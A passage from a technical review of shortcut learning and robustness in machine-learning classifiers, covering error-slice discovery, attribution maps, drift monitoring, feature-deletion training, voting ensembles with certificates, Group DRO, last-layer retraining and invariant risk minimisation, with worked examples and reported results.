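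Methods such as Domino and FACTS look for groups of errors among images that a network represents in similar ways. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that these groups are often hard to interpret because they may not match any concept people use. Other methods generate tags for each image, such as an object's colour or pose, then search for combinations of tags with many errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) ranks the combinations by error rate and size, and corrects for mistakes in the tags. Tags make the results easier to interpret, but the search can't identify a cue that has no tag.

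A search through many groups will also find some on which the model does poorly just by chance. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are random, about 43 of every 1,000 groups of 20 images will have an error rate of 25% or more. Developers should therefore test the model on new examples from each suspicious group.

These methods are hard to assess. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that there is no standard evaluation and no list of true failing groups to compare with the results. It also found that correcting one group improved accuracy on overlapping groups, so a long list of groups may reflect only a few weaknesses. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose the number of groups by rule of thumb.

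No search can find a failure that never occurs in its data, as with the ordinary held-out pictures in the stars-and-moons task.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an image by how much it affected a model's output. A tester might notice, for example, that the map for an X-ray highlights the hospital's tag instead of the patient's bones. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether such maps help testers detect reliance on the tag when they do not already suspect it.

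In one study, researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag into every training image from the pre-puberty group. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They called a network "spurious" if adding the cue switched its answer to the matching label in more than 85% of cases, and "normal" if it did so in fewer than 10%.

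When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the spurious network's maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method (1 means identical). The maps can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it. For the dog photographs, the simplest method's maps were closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

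No map can highlight the tag if none of the images a tester inspects contains it. The two networks' maps still differed on such images, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods on the hand X-rays. But a tester usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference between maps does not identify its cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues from comparisons between spurious and normal networks that some explanations may still help detect unknown cues.

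Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who did not know about the possible cues gave the spurious network a median rating of 4 without explanations and a more cautious 3 with them, but did not reject it. Among people who did know, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, so it helps only someone who already has a cue in mind.

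Newer methods still require someone to choose a suspected attribute to test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their importance to a model, then checks whether the ranking resembles that of a second model trained to detect the attribute, so nobody has to mark the cue's location. Correlated features also cause problems, as they do in scrambling tests. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues note in *ICON Decomposition* (2026) that testing one concept at a time flags concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other.

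### Inspecting single neurons

Le and colleagues looked inside their networks to see whether particular neurons specialise in the spurious feature. They started from images in which someone had marked that feature's location. For each neuron i and image j, they made an attribution map and kept only its strongest part, the region b_ij. The neuron spurious score is the average share of this region that lies inside the marked area m_j:

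s_i = (1/N) Σ_j |b_ij ∩ m_j| / |b_ij|,

where N is the number of images and |·| is the number of pixels in a region. A score of 1 means that the neuron highlights only the spurious feature.

In a ResNet-18 that classified skin lesions, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. High-scoring neurons consistently highlighted the patch, and low-scoring neurons consistently highlighted the lesion. Those in between highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%. In a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another, the average score was 0.23, and the researchers found no clear set of patch neurons.

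They also removed connections throughout the ResNet-18, keeping those that helped it classify the training images other than benign lesions with a patch. The patch then made little difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, but accuracy on those without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the connections that detected the patch had apparently also helped recognise malignant lesions.

The score is a poor measure of how much a network's answers depend on a cue. When Le and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 71%, but the neurons' average score hardly changed (from 0.40 to 0.39). The score also depends on the size of the marked area. If a background fills 70% of each picture, a neuron that highlights random places will score about 0.7.

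### Checks after release

Some faults begin only after release, so developers also need to monitor a model's inputs. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al.) describes a system that checks several petabytes of data a day for hundreds of product teams at Google. A team specifies each feature's type, its permitted values and the minimum share of examples that must include it. The team can also limit how much the feature's distribution differs between training and use, or from one batch to the next. One team discovered that a text feature arrived in lower case during use but had capital letters in the training data. Correcting the mismatch measurably improved the model.

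Such rules would catch a column that goes blank or a body temperature recorded as 98.6 when the limit is in Celsius, but they can also raise many false alarms. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed for a large technology company. On average, the method's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

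Many drift alarms compare recent inputs with a reference sample and need no labels. They can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the label if the inputs themselves look the same as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic calculated from x keeps the same distribution as long as P(x) does, even if P(y | x) changes. In its tests, such changes produced no signal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters who change their methods but keep their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones.

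These alarms also miss some corrupted features. In the earlier example of a faulty recorder that flips 37.5% of a feature's values, the two values are equally common before and after the fault. An alarm that monitors only that feature would miss the fault, but one that also monitors the feature's correlation with other features might detect it.

Alarms based on a model's error rate can detect a changed link between inputs and labels, but they need the true labels, which may arrive late or never. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that these alarms also went off when only the mix of inputs had changed, which can mislead developers about the cause and lead them to waste labels on retraining. Oda's own monitor correctly identified the kind of change, or the lack of one, in all 40 test runs on data streams where the answer was known, although 40 runs cannot rule out an error rate of up to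 about 9%.

*Time to Retrain?* (2024) discusses a compromise: having people label only some of the new examples. A small random sample is enough to reveal a large overall drop in accuracy. A model that is normally right 90% of the time should get about 45 of 50 examples right, but only about 30 if its accuracy has fallen to 60%. A failure that affects only 1% of cases is much harder to find this way, because a random sample would need about 5,000 examples to include 50 of them.

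## Can training spread reliance over more features?

Monitoring reveals a fault only after it has started to do harm, but developers can prepare for faults during training by discouraging the predictor from depending on any small set of features. These methods all need some features to carry overlapping information. Developers do not need to know which feature will fail, but they must assume something about the failure. Some methods assume an opponent who deletes the most useful features, some assume random deletion, and some allow any change to a limited number of features.

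### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis treat training as a game. The developer chooses the weights, and then an opponent who knows them sets K features of each example to zero. The opponent picks the K features with the largest contributions y·w_j·x_j. If s is the sum of those contributions, the hinge loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s).

Training minimises a constant times the total of this loss over all examples, plus half the sum of the squared weights. When K = 0, the method is the support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier.

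Suppose an example has label +1 and four features that all equal 1, and the weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The margin is 3, so the ordinary hinge loss is zero. With K = 2, the opponent deletes the first two features, so s = 3, the margin falls to 0 and the loss is 1. Four weights of 0.75 would also give a margin of 3, but deleting two features would only reduce it to 1.5, so the loss would stay at zero. The two sets of weights therefore have the same ordinary hinge loss, but the worst-case loss is lower for the even weights.

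The difficulty is that s is itself the result of a search over every way of choosing K features. For an image of 784 pixels and K = 25, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways. Globerson and Roweis avoid the search in two steps. They first let the opponent delete fractions of features, which does not change the answer, because a linear function over the allowed fractions reaches its maximum where every feature is either kept or deleted whole. They then use linear programming duality to turn the maximum into a minimum: s is the smallest possible value of

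K·z + Σ_j v_j, where z + v_j ≥ y·w_j·x_j and v_j ≥ 0 for every feature j.

The variable z acts as a threshold, and v_j is the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds it. In the example, z = 1 requires v₁ = 1 and leaves the other v_j at zero, so the total is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, which equals s. No other threshold gives a smaller total. For example, z = 0 gives 3.5 and z = 2 gives 4. Since training also minimises, a computer can choose w, z and the v_j together. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, and standard software can find its best solution.

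The program is much larger than an ordinary SVM's because it has a variable v_j for every feature of every example. With a thousand examples and a thousand features, it has about a million variables instead of about two thousand.

The opponent can delete different features from each example. This is more pessimistic than many real faults, such as a dead pixel, which affect the same feature in every example. Globerson and Roweis also considered an opponent who must delete the same K features from all examples, but they found no efficient way to solve that version. It requires trying every set of K features, which is impractical when K is around ten.

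### Tests on digits and spam

Their first test used artificial data with 20 features, one of which affected the label much more than any other. They trained on complete data, then deleted the dominant feature from a growing share of the test examples. The SVM's error rose with that share, while the error of the robust classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant. All the errors were between 20% and 30%, so the gain was moderate even though K matched the number of deleted features.

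The second test used 12 pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, with only 50 training images of each digit. As the researchers randomly deleted more pixels from the test images, up to 150 of 784, the robust classifier's error rose more slowly than the SVM's. The best K (the number of worst-case deletions assumed in training) was much smaller than the number of pixels deleted. With 50 pixels missing from fours and sevens, for example, performance improved until K reached about 25. Random deletion mostly hits unimportant pixels, so training for the 50 most damaging deletions would have been too pessimistic. In one pictured example, deleting 50 pixels chosen to do the most damage made a five look like a three.

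The spam experiments used a public collection of 4,601 messages and a private set of 5,000 from one researcher's mailbox, again with 50 training examples. On the public collection, the robust classifier did better than the SVM even when no words were missing, perhaps because the SVM had overfitted. On the private set, it did better until about 20 of the 185 terms were missing. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than labelling every message as legitimate.

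These tests show that worst-case training can help when features are deleted at random, but they only weakly test the spam problem that partly motivated it, because a real spammer chooses which words to avoid and can also add words. The researchers also chose K using separate examples with the same amount of deletion as the test set, an amount a developer would have to guess.

### A budget for the opponent and a cap on weights

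Dekel and colleagues made two main changes. First, they gave each feature an importance value and let the opponent delete any set of features whose total importance stays within a limit. Deleting one important feature might therefore count as much toward the limit as deleting ten minor ones. Second, they trained the predictor to have a margin of at least 1 when the opponent deletes as much as the limit allows, and a larger margin when more features remain.

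They also replaced the penalty on squared weights, which sets no fixed limit on any one weight, with a cap that keeps every weight between −C and C. If all features lie between −1 and 1, deleting K of them can't lower the margin by more than K·C. With C = 0.1, a predictor needs at least ten features to reach a margin of 1.

In an artificial test, the researchers generated 20 ordinary features, reversed a fifth of the labels at random, and added two features that were exact copies of the resulting label. With one copy deleted, both the SVM and the new method made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, while the new method's was 22%, just above the lowest possible. This result depended on prior knowledge, because the researchers had given each copy ten times the importance of an ordinary feature and set the total importance that could be deleted to exactly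 that of the two copies.

They then compared the methods on tumour measurements, spam and two collections of handwritten digits, against a simulated opponent that deleted features or replaced them with random noise. Their methods beat the SVM in every experiment except the one with noise in the tumour data, which have only ten features. They beat Globerson and Roweis's method on the digits, which have hundreds of partly redundant pixels, but only matched it on the tumour and spam data. The cap is therefore most useful when the weight can be spread over many features.

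The importance values also weakened the opponent, because deleting an informative pixel used up more of its deletion limit. When all pixels in the larger digit collection counted equally, even a small limit was enough to defeat every classifier tested. The reported gains are therefore for the weaker opponent. Dekel and colleagues suggest that a developer could make this opponent realistic by using more reliable sensors for the informative pixels, but ordinary faults are not less likely in a feature just because it is important.

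Replacing features with random noise is not much worse than deleting them if there are enough redundant features. Suppose an opponent replaces 100 features with independent noise that averages zero and lies between −1 and 1. If each weight is at most C, the noise typically adds up to no more than about 10C, because its positive and negative values largely cancel. 100 intact features that each contribute 0.2C in the right direction add 20C, which is enough to outweigh that noise. This doesn't hold if the opponent can choose the false values, because they could all push the score in the same direction.

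Dekel and colleagues argue that hedging across many features slows an arms race with spammers. If spammers learn to disguise one feature at a time, a filter that relies on many words lasts longer than one that relies on a few. Eventually, enough features become useless that the developer has to design new ones and retrain, so hedging only delays this work. The argument is plausible, but their experiments used a fixed opponent, and they left adaptive opponents for later work.

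### Training for the average failure

Van der Maaten and colleagues instead minimise the average loss over all the ways random corruption could alter each example. They call this marginalised corrupted features. For some loss functions, they can calculate the average exactly, without generating any corrupted examples.

Squared loss gives the simplest result. Suppose corruption sets each feature to zero with probability q and otherwise divides it by 1 − q, which keeps its average unchanged. The variance of the corrupted feature is then q/(1 − q) times x_j², and the average loss on an example is

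(w·x − y)² + [q/(1 − q)] · Σ_j (w_j·x_j)².

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the square of each feature's contribution to the score. With q = 0.5, the penalty in the four-feature example is 5.5 for the uneven weights and 2.25 for the even ones. Adding Gaussian noise of equal variance to every feature gives the usual penalty on squared weights instead.

The difference matters for weight undertraining. In Sutton and colleagues' experiment, where the strong feature was nearly α times the sum of ten weak ones, the usual penalty shrinks each weak weight to about a thousandth of its normal size at α = 10. The penalty on squared contributions only halves each weak weight, whatever the value of α, because increasing a feature's values no longer lowers the penalty for using it. Setting the strong feature to zero then halves the scores but doesn't change their signs. This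 calculation is for squared loss, while Sutton and colleagues used logistic regression, but it supports van der Maaten and colleagues' view that random deletion in training counteracts undertraining.

The researchers tested the method on 10,000 handwritten digits with random pixels deleted. When half the pixels were missing, it improved performance by 40% with squared loss and by 60% with logistic loss. The logistic version also beat Globerson and Roweis's classifier at every level of deletion. The difference in loss probably doesn't explain this result, because their classifier uses the hinge loss, which did better than the others when the researchers made no allowance for deletion.

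Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst. Their evidence supports this for random deletion, which their method assumes, but they did not test it against an opponent who chooses which pixels to delete. Average-case training also takes much less computation, and a developer who knows that one sensor fails more often than another can give that sensor a higher q.

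Deleting features during training can also improve accuracy when no features are missing at test time. On product reviews with about 2,000 training examples, it cut errors on unaltered test reviews by up to 22%. The best deletion rate was 80% to 90%, and errors rose steeply beyond that. The researchers think heavy deletion helps because only a small share of the words in a review express an opinion, and it makes the classifier more robust to the irrelevant ones.

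### Input dropout in neural networks

For most neural networks, nobody can calculate the average loss exactly, so developers use input dropout, which deletes a new random set of inputs each time the network trains on an example. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for predicting patients' survival from incomplete genomic data, also randomly varies how many features it hides for each patient, from none to half of them. The network therefore trains on both nearly complete and very incomplete records. It also receives a marker for each hidden value, to distinguish missing data from a measurement of zero.

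*MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) adds a consistency rule. The network learns to predict the label from two versions of each training row, one as recorded and one with about a fifth of the values hidden. When it is at least 95% confident in its prediction for the recorded version, it also learns to make the same prediction for the partly hidden version. The table shows average AUROC, in percent, over ten tabular datasets. The chance that a value was missing depended partly on other values in the row.

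| Model | Values missing in training | None missing in test | 15% missing in test | 30% missing in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 91.2 | 82.3 | 75.3 |
| XGBoost | 15% | 90.3 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| CatBoost | None | 89.8 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| CatBoost | 15% | 88.9 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| MIRRAMS | None | 91.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| MIRRAMS | 15% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.5 |

With 30% of test values missing, MIRRAMS led XGBoost by 12 points when the training data were complete, but by only about one point when 15% of the training values were missing. XGBoost learns from the training data how to treat missing values, and complete data contain no examples. Training XGBoost on data with missing values therefore gave it most of the benefit of MIRRAMS, though it lowered XGBoost's score on complete data by 0.9 points. CatBoost gained almost nothing from missing values in training, so this approach does not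 help every model.

MIRRAMS also had the highest score when no values were missing. Without the training loss on copies with hidden values, that score fell from 91.9 to 90.8, so hiding values during training improved accuracy on complete data. Lee and colleagues suggest that it helps by reducing overfitting.

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, stayed accurate on artificial data when researchers added irrelevant or correlated features. This doesn't show that TabPFN would stay accurate if a useful feature were missing, so tabular foundation models may still need training that spreads reliance over more features.

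### Sensors that give wrong values

Input dropout prepares a network for missing values, but a faulty sensor often reports a value that is wrong but plausible. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that estimate a quantity from other sensors' readings, such as heart rate from a wristband or a battery's charge from its voltage, current and temperature. Their benchmark has nine datasets and ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise, a constant offset and a reading that sticks at one value. Each test corrupts one sensor at one of 20 levels of severity. At the highest level, an offset shifts the reading by three standard deviations.

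For each of the six standard models tested, at least one fault made its predictions worse than always predicting the training average. The two models based on decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, were among the more robust, without special training.

The researchers then tried three remedies on a transformer network:

- **Input dropout** hid whole sensors at random during training.
- **Adversarial training** altered the readings in the direction that most increased the error.
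- **Pretraining on simulated faults** taught the network to reconstruct the correct readings from corrupted ones before it learned the main task.

These methods brought the transformer close to the most robust models, but each made it less accurate on clean data. Brandt and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed from one dataset to another, so a developer can't rely on a test from another field to choose a model. Only one sensor fails at a time in the benchmark, so it doesn't measure what happens when a shared cable or power supply disturbs several at once.

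The loss of clean accuracy seems to conflict with the gains that van der Maaten and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report. A likely explanation is that hiding inputs helps on clean data by reducing overfitting but hurts by taking weight off the most informative features. Which effect is larger depends on the data and on how strongly the model would otherwise overfit, so a developer has to measure the net effect for each task.

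### Voting over subsets of features

The ensemble described earlier failed to help because all its networks relied on the same simple feature. Giving each network different features prevents this when the simple feature is a single input. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) analyses ensembles that predict by majority vote. If nine models each use a separate 100 of 900 features, an opponent who alters four features can affect at most four votes. The other five models receive only unaltered values, and the ensemble is right if all five of them are.

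The groups of features can also overlap. If the ensemble contained a model for every possible set of 100 features, altering five features would affect about 45% of the votes, compared with up to 56% (five votes in nine) when the groups are separate. Training every such model is impossible, so developers train a random sample.

The researchers tested the idea by moving informative features to extreme values on the wrong side of their averages. One task was to identify what a small computer was doing from its radio emissions at 1,024 frequencies. Programs leave similar traces at many frequencies, so the features are highly redundant. As the researchers altered more features, an ordinary random forest eventually got nearly half its answers wrong, while the voting ensembles did much better.

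Voting worked less well on tables with fewer features. On census data with 68 features, it lowered accuracy when nothing was altered, and accuracy fell further as Mesterharm and colleagues used more models. On forest data with 54 features, it helped when one or two features were altered. When more features were altered, every method did worse than always predicting the most common label.

Splitting up the features also prevents a model from learning rules that need several of them together. Suppose the label is positive only if three particular features out of 1,000 are all present. A random subset must contain at least 794 features to have an even chance of including all three. With subsets that large, altering one feature would affect most of the models' votes.

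### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that a prediction will stay the same if at most a stated number of features change. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, obtain certificates by counting votes. Each model in their ensemble uses a separate group of features, so one altered feature can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. The prediction therefore stays the same if the number of altered features is at most half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

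For example, if 21 models vote 15 to 6, the gap is 9 and the certificate is 4. Four changed votes would leave the result at 11 to 10, and a fifth would reverse it. The guarantee holds whatever the false values are. It also covers features altered in the training data, since a corrupted column can affect only the model that uses it.

An older method, randomised ablation, hides most of the features at random and takes a vote over up to 100,000 such versions of each input. Its guarantee is only probabilistic and does not cover altered training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method gave larger certificates on all four of their datasets and was hundreds to thousands of times faster.

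The table shows what is lost as certificates get larger. A median certificate of 10 means that for at least half the test examples, the prediction is correct and stays correct after any 10 alterations. A temperature prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a house price prediction if it is within 15%.

| Task | Features | Smaller median certificate | Accuracy | Larger median certificate | Accuracy |
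|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 10 | 75.0% | 13 | 62.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 10 | 96.1% | 12 | 87.2% |
| Temperature | 128 | 1 | 85.3% | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 84.6% | 3 | 65.5% |

Raising the house-price certificate from one feature to three lowered accuracy by 19 points, and three features are still less than 1% of the total. Using more models allows larger certificates, but each model then has fewer features to work with and makes more mistakes.

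Such guarantees justify their drawbacks mainly where an attacker is likely. Ordinary faults rarely produce the most damaging values in the most damaging places, so an ensemble will usually withstand more of them than its certificate guarantees. Certificates are still useful for choosing a method, because a developer can calculate them from clean test data for any number of altered features, while the best K or q depends on how much damage the developer expects.

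A certificate is stated as a number of features, but many faults affect several features at once. If one contaminated blood sample spoils ten test results, it can change ten votes when each result belongs to a different model, but only one when they all belong to the same model. Mesterharm and colleagues advise giving features calculated from the same source to the same model. Hammoudeh and Lowd divided the features at random for their tables, which does not take shared sources into account.

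### When many features carry the same cue

Spreading weight does not help if the features sharing it all carry the same misleading cue. Suppose nine features record the background of a photograph, one records the animal, and all ten match the label in training. If training requires a total margin of 1 and penalises squared contributions, each feature contributes 0.1, so the background supplies 0.9 of the margin. For a cow on a beach, the margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the prediction is wrong. Training the model to withstand the deletion of any one feature leads to the same weights, because the other background features can replace the missing one.

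Voting fails in the same way. With one model per feature, the beach photograph gets nine votes for "camel" and one for "cow". The gap is eight votes, so altering four features would not change the wrong answer.

This is a realistic concern for images. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model evenly spaced pixels from the whole picture, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points compared with a random division. But this also gives every model pixels from the background. Putting the nine background features into a single model would reduce them to one vote, but the developer would first have to know that they carry the same cue.

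## Can training remove reliance on a spurious feature?

Training can greatly reduce reliance on a spurious feature if developers know what the feature is and have enough examples in which it points to the wrong label. Methods differ mainly in what developers must know: the group of every training example, the groups in a small separate set, or only where each example came from. Some methods need none of this information but rely on stronger assumptions about the data.

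### Balancing the groups

If developers know the group of each training example, the simplest remedy is to make all groups count equally. They can discard examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size (subsampling), or keep all the examples and give those from small groups more weight. In a balanced version of Waterbirds, the background no longer predicts the bird, so relying on it doesn't lower the average loss.

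Both versions have problems when the smallest group is tiny. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so subsampling keeps just 224 of its 4,795 training images. Reweighting keeps them all, but each of those 56 images then counts about 21 times as much as in ordinary training, and a large network can memorise them, as described earlier. Reweighting therefore helps little unless something also limits memorisation.

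Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested reweighting with such limits in their Waterbirds paper. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on the CelebA blond-hair task. But it fell slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%, on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction in that task.

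### Group DRO

Some groups are harder to learn than others, so equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, instead minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss on the training examples in group g. Training only on the current worst group can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a share q_g for every group, with the shares adding up to 1. Each step takes an example from some group g, calculates its loss ℓ and makes two updates:

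- **Shares:** multiply q_g by e^(η_q·ℓ), then rescale all the shares to add up to 1.
- **Weights:** replace θ with θ − η_θ·q_g·∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss.

The constants η_q and η_θ set the size of the updates. Suppose two groups start with equal shares, their losses stay at 2.0 and 0.1, and η_q is 0.1. After ten updates for each group, the group with the higher loss has an 87% share. If its loss later drops below the other group's, its share starts to fall.

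Group DRO also works poorly when the network memorises its training data. With standard settings, networks trained with either Group DRO or ordinary training memorised the CelebA images and scored 41.1% on the worst group. The much stronger penalty on large weights described earlier raised Group DRO's score to 86.7%, though it did not help ordinary training. Under that penalty, a network can no longer fit every training image, so the objective determines which groups it makes errors on.

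Even with the stronger penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by trial. This directs more of the training towards small groups. The change raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

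With all settings tuned, Group DRO reached worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Reweighting achieved almost nine tenths of Group DRO's improvement on the two image tasks but none of it on MultiNLI. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training, and it requires a group label for every training example.

### Retraining the last layer

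*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method that requires group labels only for a small additional set. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on data in which all groups are equally common. The earlier layers do not change, so the second step only fits a linear predictor to features the network already computes, which takes minutes even for a large dataset.

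The method can work only if those features carry information about the core feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The network scored 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, it scored 94%, about the same as a network trained on balanced data (94.7%). It could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background in the original images.

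That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may already have been able to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a zero or a one above a harder picture. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on their worst group. A new last layer could still identify the harder picture accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the images, the new layer did well on all three kinds of picture.

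A network that relies completely on a simple feature may therefore still have learned others. But the core feature can be missing from the last layer, as in the case LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important information before that layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new predictor to features from all the layers.

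Retraining the last layer also has less effect than retraining the whole network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify pictures by texture. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, one such network classified the object by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

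### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice tries to find the minority examples without group labels. Developers train a first model for a short time, record which training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second model with extra copies of those examples. If the first model has learned mainly the shortcut, most of the examples it gets wrong will contradict the shortcut.

The method copies the training examples that its first model gets wrong, so it depends on when that model stops training. An ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds and stopped early classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, so its errors would have identified most of that group. A network trained to the end classified every training image correctly and would have identified none of the group. The method also copies mislabeled examples, because it can't distinguish them from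 examples that contradict the shortcut.

Developers usually choose the stopping point and the number of copies by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set used for tuning. They therefore need group labels for the validation set, though not for the training set. The table shows worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled, partly from earlier papers. In CivilComments, a model must recognise toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can mislead it.

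| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Subsampling | Training and tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | New last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

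Last-layer retraining roughly matched Group DRO with far fewer group labels. Just Train Twice used group labels only for tuning and came within one point of both methods on CivilComments, but scored well below them on CelebA.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes developers know only the source of each example, such as the hospital where a scan was made. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, treats each source as a separate environment. It assumes that the core feature predicts the label in the same way in every environment, while the spurious feature's link with the label varies. The objective is to

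minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

Here Φ turns an input into features, w turns those features into a prediction, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The method looks for features for which the same w gives the lowest average loss in every environment.

Colored MNIST shows how requiring one predictor to be best in every training environment can exclude a spurious feature. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so the best colour-based predictor has a different confidence in each, and no single colour-based predictor is best in both. Shape matches the label equally often in both environments, so the same shape-based predictor is best in both.

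This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the model's score by a number v and penalise the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to v at v = 1. A slope of zero means the environment's loss would not improve if the model became slightly more or less confident. The penalty raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 17.1% to 66.9%, where a model that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75%.

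With too few environments, spurious features can also satisfy the condition. Suppose two spurious features average 2 and 1 times the label at one hospital, and 1 and 2 times the label at another, with the same amount of noise in both. Each feature's link with the label varies, but their sum averages 3 times the label at both hospitals. A predictor based on the sum therefore satisfies the condition but fails at a third hospital where both links are reversed.

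Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear model of the data, the method is guaranteed to exclude the spurious features only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses some of them can meet the condition and have a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only core features. For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that incurs almost no penalty but acts like an ordinarily trained one on data unlike the training environments. If a developer has scans from three hospitals, and the hospitals could differ in dozens of ways, the method isn't guaranteed to work.

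### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, whereas a generative classifier learns P(x | y), the probability of the whole input given each label. The generative classifier then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the highest P(x | y)·P(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from modern image and text generators in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

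For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to estimate the noise added to a picture. To classify a new picture, they added random noise and ran the model once with each possible label. They repeated this with 100 or more samples of noise and chose the label that gave the lowest average error. For text, they trained a language model that receives the label before the first word, and chose the label that made the text most probable.

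A generative classifier keeps learning after it has found one good cue. A grass background may be enough to predict a bird's label, but it isn't enough to model what the bird looks like, so the classifier can still lower its loss by learning more. On CivilComments, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished in an ordinary classifier, as gradient starvation predicts, but rose slightly in the generative classifier.

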